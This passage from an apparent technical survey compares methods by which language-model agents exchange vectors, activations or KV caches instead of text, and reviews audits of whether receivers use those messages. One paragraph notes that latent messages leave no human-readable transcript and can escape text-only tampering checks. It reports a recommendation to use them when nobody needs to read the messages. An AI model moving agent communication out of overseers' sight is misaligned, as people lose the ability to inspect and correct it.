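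A vector has enough room for the details. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, while 180 tokens from Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 need at most about 2,700 bits. Sorokin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuratov and colleagues (2025) that stored 1,568 tokens in a single vector without loss, by optimizing the vector for that one text. When Sorokin and colleagues did this for every chunk of code, their score on a second benchmark, RepoEval, rose from 42.7% to 43.9%, but preparing a project took 30 minutes instead of 35 seconds. The harder problem is to train an encoder that stores the details in one pass, in a form the language model can use.

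The evidence on material unlike the training data is mixed. xRAG recovered 28% of the names and numbers in new passages and 25% of those in passages from its training set, so it had not simply memorized the training passages. A projector tuned only on summaries scored 43.4% on question answering, compared with 44.6% for one tuned on the full mixture. DEX-Comp did better than an untrained full-text model on questions about Covid and on fact-checking, but worse on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The worked maths examples were unlike anything in xRAG's instruction data, which may be why compressing them hurt performance so much.

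### Can another model use the same vectors?

In the xRAG experiments, Mistral and Mixtral used the same stored retrieval embeddings, but each language model needed its own projector. Someone who switches to a new language model therefore has to train a new projector but can keep the stored embeddings. Mistral could also use embeddings from seven different retrieval models, again with a separate projector for each, and its average score ranged from 40.5% to 44.5% depending on the retrieval model.

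Soft tokens are less portable, because training fits them to one language model's input space. Guo and colleagues also built DEX-Comp on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, where it again outperformed untrained models reading the full text. But its compressor is a copy of the language model it serves, so switching models means training a new compressor and compressing every document again. SeleCom has no stored vectors to replace, and its small model can come from a different family than the answering model, but the two still have to be trained together.

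One could try to translate each retrieval model's embeddings, as vec2vec does, and reuse an existing projector instead of training a new one for each model. Any details the translation loses would add to those the projector already loses.

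## How do AI agents pass internal states to one another?

Many AI systems split a task among several language models, or several copies of one model, each with its own instructions. One agent might plan, another criticize the plan and a third write the answer. Agents normally send each other text, but in latent communication they pass embeddings, activations or KV caches instead, much as a retrieval system can pass a document to a language model as soft tokens.

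Papers on these methods usually report that they are several times faster than text and slightly more accurate. Most of the methods are faster because the sender no longer writes its message one token at a time. The gains in accuracy are less certain because they depend heavily on which text-based system is used for comparison.

### What text leaves out, and what it costs

To write a token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token and discards the probabilities. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which LLaMA-2-70B wrote "9" where the correct digit was "6". An agent that reads the "9" doesn't receive the probability that the sender gave to "6".

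Liu estimates that one token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while an activation of 4,096 numbers has room for more than 40,000. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) calculate that one activation in Qwen3-8B can hold as much information as 377 tokens. The same figure results if each of the 4,096 numbers can take only three values, which gives about as many combinations as there are sequences of 377 tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000. Both estimates describe capacity and don't show that a model stores that much useful information in an activation, or that another model could read it. xRAG's soft tokens, for example, had room for far more detail than Mistral could recover from them.

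The delay from writing messages is easier to measure. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed two small Qwen models on multiple-choice questions. The sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, while the receiver took 32 milliseconds to process its prompt, including the message. The full exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, compared with 308 for the receiver working alone. When the sender passed on its KV cache instead of writing, the exchange took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to translate the cache.

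People can read text, and it works between any two models, including commercial ones whose activations outsiders can't access. Latent messages leave no readable transcript, and text-only checks can miss tampering with a cache. Liu therefore recommends latent communication when closely linked agents need to be fast, their models share a representation space or can be aligned, and nobody needs to read their intermediate messages.

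### Three choices in designing a message

Liu's survey classifies 18 works by three choices: what the sender transmits, how the sender's spaces and layers correspond to the receiver's, and how the receiver combines the message with its own computation. For example, in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li send a single activation from a chosen layer of the sender to a layer of the receiver and merge it with one of the receiver's own activations. The table describes seven methods in these terms.

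| Method | What the sender transmits | Which spaces and layers correspond | How the message enters the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Averaged token embeddings | Shared vocabulary; output to input | As extra input vectors |
| Ramesh and Li | One activation | Shared coordinates; one chosen layer to another | Replaces the last token's activation, or is added to or averaged with it |
| Interlat | A sequence of last-layer activations | Trained adapter; last layer to input | As extra input vectors |
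| LatentMAS | The KV cache of every layer | Copies of one model; each layer to itself | In front of the receiver's own cache |
| KVComm | The KV cache of some layers | Versions of one base model; each layer to itself | In front of the receiver's own cache |
| Cache-to-Cache | The KV cache of a shared prompt | Trained network; layers counted back from the output | Added to the receiver's own cache |
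| Dense latent communication | The KV cache of every matched layer | Trained adapter; layers at equal relative depth | As a cache the receiver can attend to |

The middle choice is the alignment problem that also arises in stitching and steering. Copies of the same model need no map, nor do most versions fine-tuned from the same base, but different models need a learned map. Connecting different models this way amounts to stitching them together while both are working on a task, and developers must again choose between task-loss matching and direct matching.

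Steering vectors and compressed documents are similar to the internal states that agents pass to one another, but more limited. A steering vector stays the same for every input, and most systems compress a document before anyone asks a question. An agent's message can also include intermediate results from its current task.

### Averaged embeddings and single activations

CIPHER, the method of Pham and colleagues, keeps the probabilities that ordinary writing discards. At each step the sender computes

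m = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and pᵢ is the probability the sender gives it. If the sender gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.4, then m lies 60% of the way from the embedding of "6" to the embedding of "9". The sender feeds m back into itself in place of a token and computes the next vector. It stops when the token nearest to the new vector is the one that marks the end of a text.

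Pham and colleagues use these vectors in debates. Each model answers the question, receives the other models' vectors as part of its prompt, and revises its answer. After the last round, a nearest-token search converts the vectors back into words. The models must share a tokenizer but need no further training. Each vector is an average of ordinary embeddings, so it is closer to a model's normal input than a trained soft token is.

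On five reasoning tasks, CIPHER scored 0.5–5.0% higher than the same kind of debate in text. The three largest test sets had 200 questions each, so half a percentage point is a single question and the smallest gains mean little. CIPHER also doesn't save writing time, because the sender still produces one vector per step.

Ramesh and Li's method sends far less, only the sender's last-token activation from a middle layer, such as layer 16 of 32. The system replaces the receiver's last-token activation with this one, or adds or averages the two, and the receiver's remaining layers continue from the result. Replacing the activation is model stitching at a single token without a stitching layer, while adding it is steering with a vector made from one input.

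Liu reports that this method improved accuracy by up to 27% over text. But *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) found that in the later layers, the last token's activation matters more to the output than any other token's. Overwriting it, or averaging it with another model's, therefore damages the information the receiver has computed about its own question.

### A whole sequence of activations

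*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, a method that sends one activation for every token of a message. The sender writes a plan in ordinary text, and the system records the last-layer activation just before each token. The receiver gets these activations instead of the text. A small trained adapter rescales them and places them in the receiver's input between two special tokens that mark the start and end of the message.

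The receiver has to learn to use such input. Du and colleagues train it, together with the adapter, to minimize a sum of three terms:

- The task term rewards correct actions.
- The separation term rewards the receiver for making different predictions when it gets a message from another task, so that it can't simply ignore the message.
- The alignment term keeps its predictions close to those it would make from the text of the plan. Without it, the receiver could satisfy the separation term by producing odd words.

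Training also replaces a varying share of the message, from none to all of it, with the ordinary embeddings of the plan's words, so that the receiver has some familiar input to start from. Without this replacement, success on the main test fell from 70% to 33%, and without the adapter it fell to 4%.

The main test was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has 20 steps to complete a household task, such as putting a clean mug on a shelf. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, for kinds of task seen in training and for unseen kinds. All the receivers were fine-tuned on the game.

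| Receiver | No plan, seen | Text plan, seen | Activations, seen | No plan, unseen | Text plan, unseen | Activations, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 57.1 | 57.9 | 61.2 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.7 | 67.1 | 70.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 69.4 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 70.9 |

In this game, activations always did best, beating a text plan by 0.1 to 6.7 points. The text plan added at most about 2 points, so there wasn't much for a message to improve. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the text plan did better overall (38.4% compared with 36.9%), though activations were slightly ahead on the hardest problems. A Llama receiver trained on messages from Qwen did at least as well as one trained on messages from another Llama model, so the adapter and the receiver's training can evidently work across two model families.

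In this form, Interlat saves no writing time because the sender still takes 9.19 seconds to write out the plan. Du and colleagues therefore trained a second sender to produce a short message without writing text. It feeds its last activation back in as its next input, once for each vector in the message. This sender produced an eight-vector message in 0.39 seconds, 24 times faster than writing the plan, and a small extra module cut the time to 0.20 seconds.

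With eight vectors, the 7B Qwen receiver completed 66.4% of seen tasks and 60.5% of unseen ones, about the same as a receiver trained without a plan. Compressing the message this far therefore gave a 24-fold speed-up but lost nearly all the benefit. A message of 128 vectors, about 29% of the full length, kept roughly half the benefit on seen tasks (68.1%) and took 2.25 seconds.

### Relaying a cache between copies of one model

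LatentMAS, the method of Zou and colleagues, requires no training, because all the agents are copies of one model. In the basic version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn:

1. The planner processes the question and its instructions, which fills its KV cache.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it multiplies its last-layer activation by a matrix W and takes the result as its next input. It repeats this up to 80 times, and each step adds keys and values to the cache.
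3. The system places the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's. The critic processes its own instructions while attending to everything the planner computed, takes its own steps, and passes on the longer cache.
4. The refiner does the same. The solver then writes the answer in text.

The matrix W is needed because a last-layer activation differs considerably from an ordinary input vector. Every token has one row in the model's final matrix and another in its embedding table, and W is the least-squares map from the first set of rows to the second. Emb2Emb’s regression between two models is of the same kind, but W connects the output and input of a single model. On three tasks, using W raised accuracy by 2.3–5.3%.

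Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless, meaning that receiving the cache has the same effect as processing the sender's vectors again. This doesn't guarantee that the receiver uses the vectors. Audits of these systems swap or delete messages to test whether it does.

The paper's headline result is an accuracy gain of up to 14.6% over a single model, averaged across nine benchmarks. The average gain over the same agents exchanging text was 2.8%, or 4.6% when three specialists report to a summarizer. Most of the improvement over a single model therefore came from using several agents, however they communicated. LatentMAS was about four times faster than the text agents but often slower than one model. On school maths problems, Qwen3-14B took 536 seconds as a single model, 1,952 with LatentMAS and 3,729 with text agents.

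*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared LatentMAS with text agents again, using three models and seven benchmarks. Text agents were more accurate in 18 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations. The table shows the Qwen3-8B results beside those of Zou and colleagues (2025).

| Benchmark | 2025, text agents | 2025, LatentMAS | 2026, text agents | 2026, LatentMAS |
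|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 97.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 94.6 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 80.5 | 80.5 | 89.6 | 80.5 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 69.5 | 74.6 | 79.3 | 74.6 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 43.4 | 45.5 | 57.0 | 46.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 76.6 | 46.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 53.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 36.6 |

On the first five benchmarks, LatentMAS scored almost the same in both studies. On code and graduate science, the text agents scored about 10 to 14 points higher in the second study. Part of the reason may be that Zou and colleagues limited answers on the code benchmarks to 4,096 tokens, which may have cut off some of the text agents' work, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192. The limit can't explain the science result, because both studies allowed 8,192 tokens there. On the competition problems, LatentMAS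 scored lower in the second study, though each of those tests has only 30 questions.

The claim that LatentMAS is more accurate than text agents therefore looks weak, but LatentMAS is still faster in most cases. In the 2026 study, Qwen3-8B took 88 seconds to answer a science question with LatentMAS and 246 seconds with text agents. Other researchers have begun to build on LatentMAS. *SkillMem* (2026), for example, adds a compact external memory of skills to it.

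### Sending part of a document's cache

Shi and colleagues test their method, KVComm, by giving the sender a document and the receiver a question about it. The sender processes the document once, without generating any text, and sends the keys and values from a subset of its layers. The receiver attends to them at the same layers while it processes the question.

To choose the layers, they give each layer l a score:

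score(l) = α · attention(l) + (1 − α) · exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here attention(l) is the amount of attention from the question's tokens to the document's tokens at layer l, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across layers. The second term favors layers near a chosen depth μ, because Shi and colleagues expect the middle layers to hold the most transferable information. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. A single example is enough to choose the layers for a whole dataset.

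KVComm copies keys and values without a map, so both models must be versions of the same base model. The table compares it with other kinds of message on HotpotQA, for three pairs of models. The score, F1, measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer.

| Message | Llama 3.2 3B pair | Qwen2.5 7B pair | Falcon3 7B pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Text debate | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
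| CIPHER | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| One activation, averaged | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| KVComm, 30% of layers | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| KVComm, 50% of layers | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| KVComm, 70% of layers | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| The document itself, as text | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

A single activation conveyed almost nothing about the document. The difficulty of HotpotQA doesn't fully explain this, because with the Llama pair the activation also didn't help on one of two simpler tasks that Shi and colleagues rebuilt in the style of Ramesh and Li. It did help on the other task, scoring at least 0.45, compared with 0.32 for no message. CIPHER beat the text debate with one pair and did much worse with the other two.

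The text debate was at a disadvantage because the sender had to write about the document without knowing the question. Forwarding the document itself as text scored best with all three model pairs, but KVComm needed 2.5 to 6 times less computation. The choice of layers matters most when the sender transmits few of them. With the Llama pair, a random 30% of layers scored 0.18, compared with 0.46 for the best 30%, while a random 70% scored 0.62, almost as much as the best 70%.

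### Caches from a different model

Unrelated models differ in the coordinates of their keys and values, and often in their tokens too. Cache-to-Cache, the method of Fu and colleagues, handles this for two models that have both processed the same question. At each layer n, the receiver's cache becomes

Cₙ + gₙ · Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ)

where Cₙ is the receiver's own cache, Sₙ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, Fₙ is a small trained network, and gₙ is a switch that training turns on or off for each layer. Layers match by counting back from the output. To match tokens, the system turns each receiver token back into text, splits that text with the sender's tokenizer, and keeps the sender token that covers most of it.

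Fu and colleagues freeze both language models and train only the networks between them, using 500,000 general examples. They use task-loss matching, which adjusts these networks so that the receiver predicts the correct response.

An experiment with one model suggested that a better cache could help a model that already has the question. The researchers gave the model worked examples before each question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache and kept only the question's part. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 62.3%, compared with 63.4% when the examples stayed, so the question's own keys and values held most of the benefit. With caches from a different model, the researchers report average accuracy 6.4–14.2% higher than that of the individual models and 3.1–5.4% higher than with text messages, and answers 2.5 times faster than with text.

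Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, also tested receivers that can't see the question and must rely on the message. They first passed caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B and blanked out parts to measure how much of the cache such a receiver needs. The cache has 288 groups of keys and values, eight in each of 36 layers. When the receiver could see the question, 10 groups were enough for 88% accuracy on school maths problems, compared with 92% for all 288. Ten groups chosen at random did just as well, which suggests that this receiver hardly needed the message. When the receiver couldn't see the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups, then reached 83% with 250 and 88% with all 288.

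They therefore translate the whole cache, an approach they call dense alignment. Keys encode each token's position as a rotation that depends on the model. The adapter removes the sender's rotation, converts each group with its own small network, multiplies the result by a learned weight between 0 and 1, and applies the receiver's rotation. They first train the adapter to reproduce the cache the receiver would compute for the same text, and then reward correct answers. Mai and colleagues trained their stitches between vision models in a similar order.

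The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen3-4B as the receiver. Training included examples from the first three kinds of task but not the last three.

| Benchmark | Receiver alone | With text message | With Cache-to-Cache | With dense alignment | Dense alignment, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4 | 89.4 | 72.5 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| MATH-500 | 44.2 | 63.2 | 37.4 | 83.4 | 81.6 |
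| ARC-Challenge | 89.2 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 65.0 | 79.4 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 77.1 |
| MedQA | 47.7 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 66.3 | 64.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 87.0 | 77.2 | 89.6 | 90.0 |

In the last column, the receiver did about as well from the translated cache alone as from the cache and the question together, so the cache must have contained the question in a usable form. With Cache-to-Cache, the same receiver solved 0.4% of the GSM8K problems when it couldn't see the question. An adapter for Mistral 7B as the sender also worked, and the receiver scored 90.4% on GSM8K and 79.6% on MATH-500 when it could see the question.

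The comparison with text is harder to interpret. Text messages did better than dense alignment in all six pairs of Qwen3 models on MMLU-Redux, which was not in the training data, and in five of six on MedQA. The adapter had trained on the kinds of maths problem it was tested on, while the receiver working alone or with text had no such training. The baseline scores also look low. Qwen3-14B alone scored 46.4% on MATH-500, below the smaller Qwen3-8B's 49.2%, which suggests that the scores reflect something besides ability, such as answers cut off at a length limit. Qwen3-4B alone wrote about 994 tokens per answer, while receivers with a translated cache wrote 400–500, so part of the adapter's effect may be to make the receiver's answers shorter.

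A much simpler way to help a receiver that can't see the question is to send it the question as text. It would then score the same as the receiver alone. In the table, dense alignment with a hidden question beats that score on every benchmark, but with Qwen3-4B as the sender and Qwen3-14B as the receiver, it falls below the receiver's score on five of the six.

In another test, two senders each had one of the documents needed for a HotpotQA question, and a third agent, the receiver, had to answer it. With translated caches from 8B senders, the 4B receiver gave the exact answer 56% of the time, compared with 36% when it had all the documents as text. The adapter had trained on about 20,000 HotpotQA examples and the text-only receiver on none, so the comparison has the same weakness as the claims that a compressed document outperforms the original text.

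### How large is a message?

For each token, a KV cache takes up

layers × 2 × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and eight key-value heads of width 128. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, that makes 36 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kB per token. The estimates of Chen, Zhang and colleagues agree with this. Their senders' prompts averaged about 184 tokens, and the caches came to 27–30 MB per question, compared with 3–4 kB for a text message.

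The table gives the size of different messages about a 1,000-token text, calculated for Qwen3-8B. Plain text is counted as four bytes per token.

| Message | Size |
|---|---|
| The text itself | 4 kB |
| One activation, or one steering vector | 8 kB |
| Eight activations, as in compressed Interlat | 66 kB |
| KV cache of one layer | 4.1 MB |
| One activation or averaged embedding per token | 8.2 MB |
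| KV cache of 11 layers (30%) | 45 MB |
| KV cache of all 36 layers | 147 MB |

Size matters little if both agents run on the same chip, because the receiver can use the cache where it is. Over a network it can decide whether the method is worthwhile. Liu gives the condition:

time saved > setup + size / bandwidth + translation + insertion

Sending 147 MB takes about 0.12 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits per second and about 12 seconds over one of 100 megabits per second. At the speed Fu and colleagues measured, a sender would need about 16 seconds to write 1,000 tokens, so sending the cache could save time even over the slower link if the alternative is writing a new message that long. If the text already exists, sending 4 kB of it for the receiver to process is almost certainly faster over the slower link. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy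 for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats this choice between text and caches as something for the system to optimize.

One way to shrink a cache is to store its numbers with fewer bits. Liu cites a method that makes caches five to six times smaller this way with little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues achieve a much larger reduction with KITE, a version of LatentMAS that sends the cache of a single layer. This cuts the message to 1/36 of its size for Qwen3-4B and 8B (about 4 kB per token) and to 1/28 for a Llama model with 28 layers.

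To find the layer, they let the solver write an answer with the full cache and record its last-layer activations. They then have it process the same answer with only one layer's cache and measure how far those activations move. They repeat this for every layer and choose the one whose cache gives the smallest average change over 350 medical and maths questions. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 17, near the middle. Agents also start their wordless steps at that layer, feeding the last activation into it and skipping the layers below.

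KITE was more accurate than LatentMAS in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, and more accurate than text agents in 10. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 48.9% on graduate science questions, compared with 36.8% for LatentMAS and 51.0% for text. It was up to three times faster than LatentMAS, though it often took longer on the hardest benchmarks because the solver wrote more. With Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, KITE's messages come to 5.6 MB, while the text agents' messages would come to about 7 kB if sent as plain text. Zhang and colleagues report that KITE's messages are smaller than text because they count each word of text as a full embedding.

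Surprisingly, deleting 35 of 36 layers from a message improved the answer, and adding layers back generally made it worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sending a single layer filters out redundant or conflicting information. In support, they show that the solver was much less sure of its next word when it had the full cache. But the solver also sees the question, so the message may mostly confuse it, in which case sending fewer layers would do less harm and produce the same pattern. Testing the solver without any message could help distinguish these explanations, but their comparison doesn't include that test.

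## Does the receiver use what the sender sent?

A receiver may answer more questions correctly with a message than without one even if it doesn't use the message's content. The message may only help it format its answers, or the improvement may come from training the layers that connect the two models. Several 2026 studies tested this by giving receivers messages that belonged to other questions. On standard benchmarks, the wrong message often worked about as well as the right one. When only the sender had the facts needed for an answer, the right message made a very large difference in some systems.

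### System gain and pairing gain

Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, measure the receiver's accuracy under three conditions: alone, with the sender's message about the current question (matched), and with one about a different question (mismatched). They then define

system gain = matched − alone

pairing gain = matched − mismatched

Suppose a receiver answers 60% of questions correctly on its own, 75% with the right message and 74% with a mismatched one. The system gain is 15 points, but the pairing gain is only 1 point. The receiver would do almost as well if the sender were working on a different question, so a better sender wouldn't help much.

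A large pairing gain can mislead too, because

pairing gain = system gain + (alone − mismatched)

and the last term is the harm that a mismatched message does. If the mismatched message lowers accuracy to 45%, the pairing gain is 30 points, but half of that is harm. This still shows that the receiver reacts to the content. It doesn't show that the right message is worth 30 points to anyone.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, also conclude that a difference in accuracy isn't enough to show that information passed between two models.

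### Four kinds of replacement cache

The most thorough test so far is an August 2026 audit of three released systems. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, intercepted the KV cache on its way to the receiver and replaced it with one of the following:

- A mismatched cache is the one the sender computed for another question in the same batch.
- An irrelevant cache comes from a sender that processed facts of the same form that can't answer the question.
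- A zeroed cache has the right shape, but every number in it is 0.
- A random cache contains noise with the same average and spread as the real cache at each layer.

The mismatched cache is the fairest control. Shuffling the caches within a batch keeps the same set of caches and changes only which question each one is paired with. A zeroed or random cache is unlike anything a language model normally processes, so accuracy may drop for that reason alone.

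On an ordinary benchmark, a pairing gain of zero could mean either that the cache contains nothing the receiver can use or that the receiver doesn't need the cache. Cheng and colleagues therefore also built a task that the receiver can't solve without the sender.

### Facts that only the sender had

In this task, the sender processes four invented facts, such as that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel". The receiver then sees one signal word and must choose which of four names, labeled A to D, it belongs to. The names and words are random strings generated for the test, so no model could have learned them in training. Cheng and colleagues ran 500 questions three times with LatentMAS, in which the agents are copies of one model and pass on their whole cache. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

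| Model | Right cache | Irrelevant cache | Mismatched cache | Zeroed cache | Facts as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7 | 22.7 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 24.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9 | 22.7 | 13.7 | 9.3 | 100 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 85.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 0 | 99.9 |
| phi-4 | 99.9 | 23.5 | 12.9 | 0 | 100 |

Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache, but scored only 23–25% in each run with an irrelevant one, about what guessing among four options would give. The result held when the researchers put the facts into short paragraphs.

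Most of the models scored well below chance with mismatched caches because the receivers based their answers on those caches. About 64% of Qwen3-8B's answers were the right letter for the question the cache came from, compared with 21–23% when the cache was irrelevant. When the researchers also gave the receiver the correct facts as text, the score returned to 100% despite the mismatched cache.

These results show that a cache can carry specific information to a copy of the same model, but not what form that information takes. The sender processed the question along with the facts, so its cache may have contained the answer as well as the facts.

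They also don't show that the sender's wordless reasoning steps, which LatentMAS calls latent thoughts, contributed anything. LatentMAS has a setting that deletes the cache of the prompt and passes on only the vectors from those steps. Under that setting, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both right and mismatched caches. This suggests that the useful content was in the ordinary cache of the text. However, only about a fifth of the answers were readable, so the setting may simply have left the receiver unable to answer properly.

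### The same system on standard benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues then repeated the test on school maths (GSM8K), school science (ARC-Challenge) and medical exam questions (MedQA), where both agents can see the question. Each figure is an average of five runs of 500 questions.

| Model and benchmark | Receiver alone | Right cache | Mismatched cache | Zeroed cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 92.0 |
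| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | – | 93.6 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, ARC-Challenge | – | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.5 |

Because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, the researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2.8 points in either direction. They chose that margin from the average advantage over text agents that Zou and colleagues reported for LatentMAS. All seven rows passed, and in four of them the data also rule out a difference of more than 1.5 points. The only detectable benefit of the right cache was 1.5 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Mistral-Nemo showed no benefit, but its results varied too much to establish equivalence.

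Random caches lowered accuracy to between 0 and 2% in every row, so the receivers weren't ignoring the cache. On GSM8K, only 7 of the 500 mismatched caches came from a question with the same answer, so they weren't supplying the right answer by luck.

On MedQA, the cache had a large effect that depended little on its content. Zeroing the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a mismatched one, about a different patient, lowered it by only 0.4. Of the 14.7 points, 3.7 are damage from the zeroed cache itself, since the receiver scored that much higher with no cache. Another 10.6 points come from having any real cache, even a mismatched one.

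Much of that benefit probably comes from formatting. The scoring program couldn't read 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers when the receiver worked alone, compared with 34 when it had the right cache. Among the readable answers, about 82% were correct when the receiver worked alone and 76% when it had the right cache. That comparison is biased against the cache if harder questions produce more unreadable answers, but it leaves little reason to think the sender contributed medical knowledge.

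The cache lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by more than 7 points, no matter which question it came from. This result and KITE's success with a single layer both suggest that a full cache may mostly interfere with a receiver that already has the question.

The audit leaves out the benchmarks where LatentMAS reports its largest gains, such as the MBPP+ programming problems, because those test sets have fewer than 500 questions. A pairing gain could still exist on those benchmarks.

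### Three systems, three verdicts

Cheng and colleagues also used the task with invented facts to test KVComm, which sends the cache of selected layers, and Cache-to-Cache, which translates the cache of a different model. The receiver was Qwen3-8B each time.

| System | Right cache | Irrelevant cache | Mismatched cache | Zeroed cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, all 36 layers | 100 | 24.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
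| KVComm, 11 layers | 31.6 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 24.3 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 6.0 |

KVComm passed on some specific information. Its pairing gain was positive in all three runs (7 to 11 points), but about a tenth the size of LatentMAS's. It might do better with more layers, as it usually did in Shi and colleagues' tests.

The researchers detected no transfer of specific information with Cache-to-Cache. The receiver did better with a translated cache than with a zeroed one, but which facts the sender had processed made no difference. Presenting the facts as prose, which is closer to the text the translation networks were trained on, didn't help.

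The test is hard for Cache-to-Cache, which its developers designed for two models that have both processed the same text. Cheng and colleagues say their result doesn't make the method's reported benchmark gains false. Still, the result agrees with an earlier finding by Chen, Zhang and colleagues that Cache-to-Cache solved almost no problems when they hid the question from the receiver.

Transferring a cache doesn't always work, even between copies of the same model. LatentMAS produced repeated fragments of text with Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers traced this to a rescaling step that shrank the model's activations about 83-fold.

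### How can the wrong message help?

If Cache-to-Cache transmits so little, something else must explain its benchmark gains. Wu and colleagues tested the released version with Qwen2.5 0.5B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. They also ran LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B.

| System and benchmark | System gain | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache, OpenBookQA | 13.40 | 0.00 |
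| Cache-to-Cache, ARC-Challenge | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS, ARC-Challenge | 4.86 | 0.60 |

In a fifth test, LatentMAS on GSM8K, the pairing gain was also no more than 0.60 points. To check that the released version of Cache-to-Cache was typical, the researchers trained several of their own. In 13 of 20 comparisons, the pairing gain was indistinguishable from zero, and the largest gain was 2.8 points.

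Cache-to-Cache can produce such gains because its trained networks also take in the receiver's own cache, so they can learn to improve it regardless of what the sender sends. When Wu and colleagues averaged the networks' outputs over several mismatched messages, the receiver kept 93–96% of the accuracy it had with the right message.

Qwen3-0.6B also had plenty of room for such an improvement. On MMLU-Redux, a four-option test of general knowledge, it scored 30.63% alone when it had to answer immediately and 42.92% with Cache-to-Cache. In another part of the study, it scored 45.19% without help by writing a short explanation before its answer.

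With Qwen2.5 0.5B as the receiver, replacing a 0.6B sender with an 8B one raised the sender's own accuracy by 29.85 points but raised accuracy with Cache-to-Cache by only 3.54. One would expect a larger gain from a more accurate sender if the channel carried real content.

### Sending a draft answer

Wu and colleagues designed Draft-KV to transmit something worth reading. The sender first attempts the question, and the message consists of the keys and values from that attempt:

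1. The sender writes a brief explanation and an answer, up to 512 tokens.
2. The system records the sender's keys and values at the tokens of this draft, in four layers.
3. In each of these layers, one matrix converts the keys to the receiver's format and another converts the values.
4. Four of the receiver's layers attend to the converted vectors as a separate memory, alongside the receiver's own cache. Trained switches, which start at zero, control how much the result counts.

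Both language models stay frozen. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5 0.5B as the receiver, each matrix has 1,024 × 128 entries. The interface has about 1.05 million weights in total, 348 times fewer than Cache-to-Cache.

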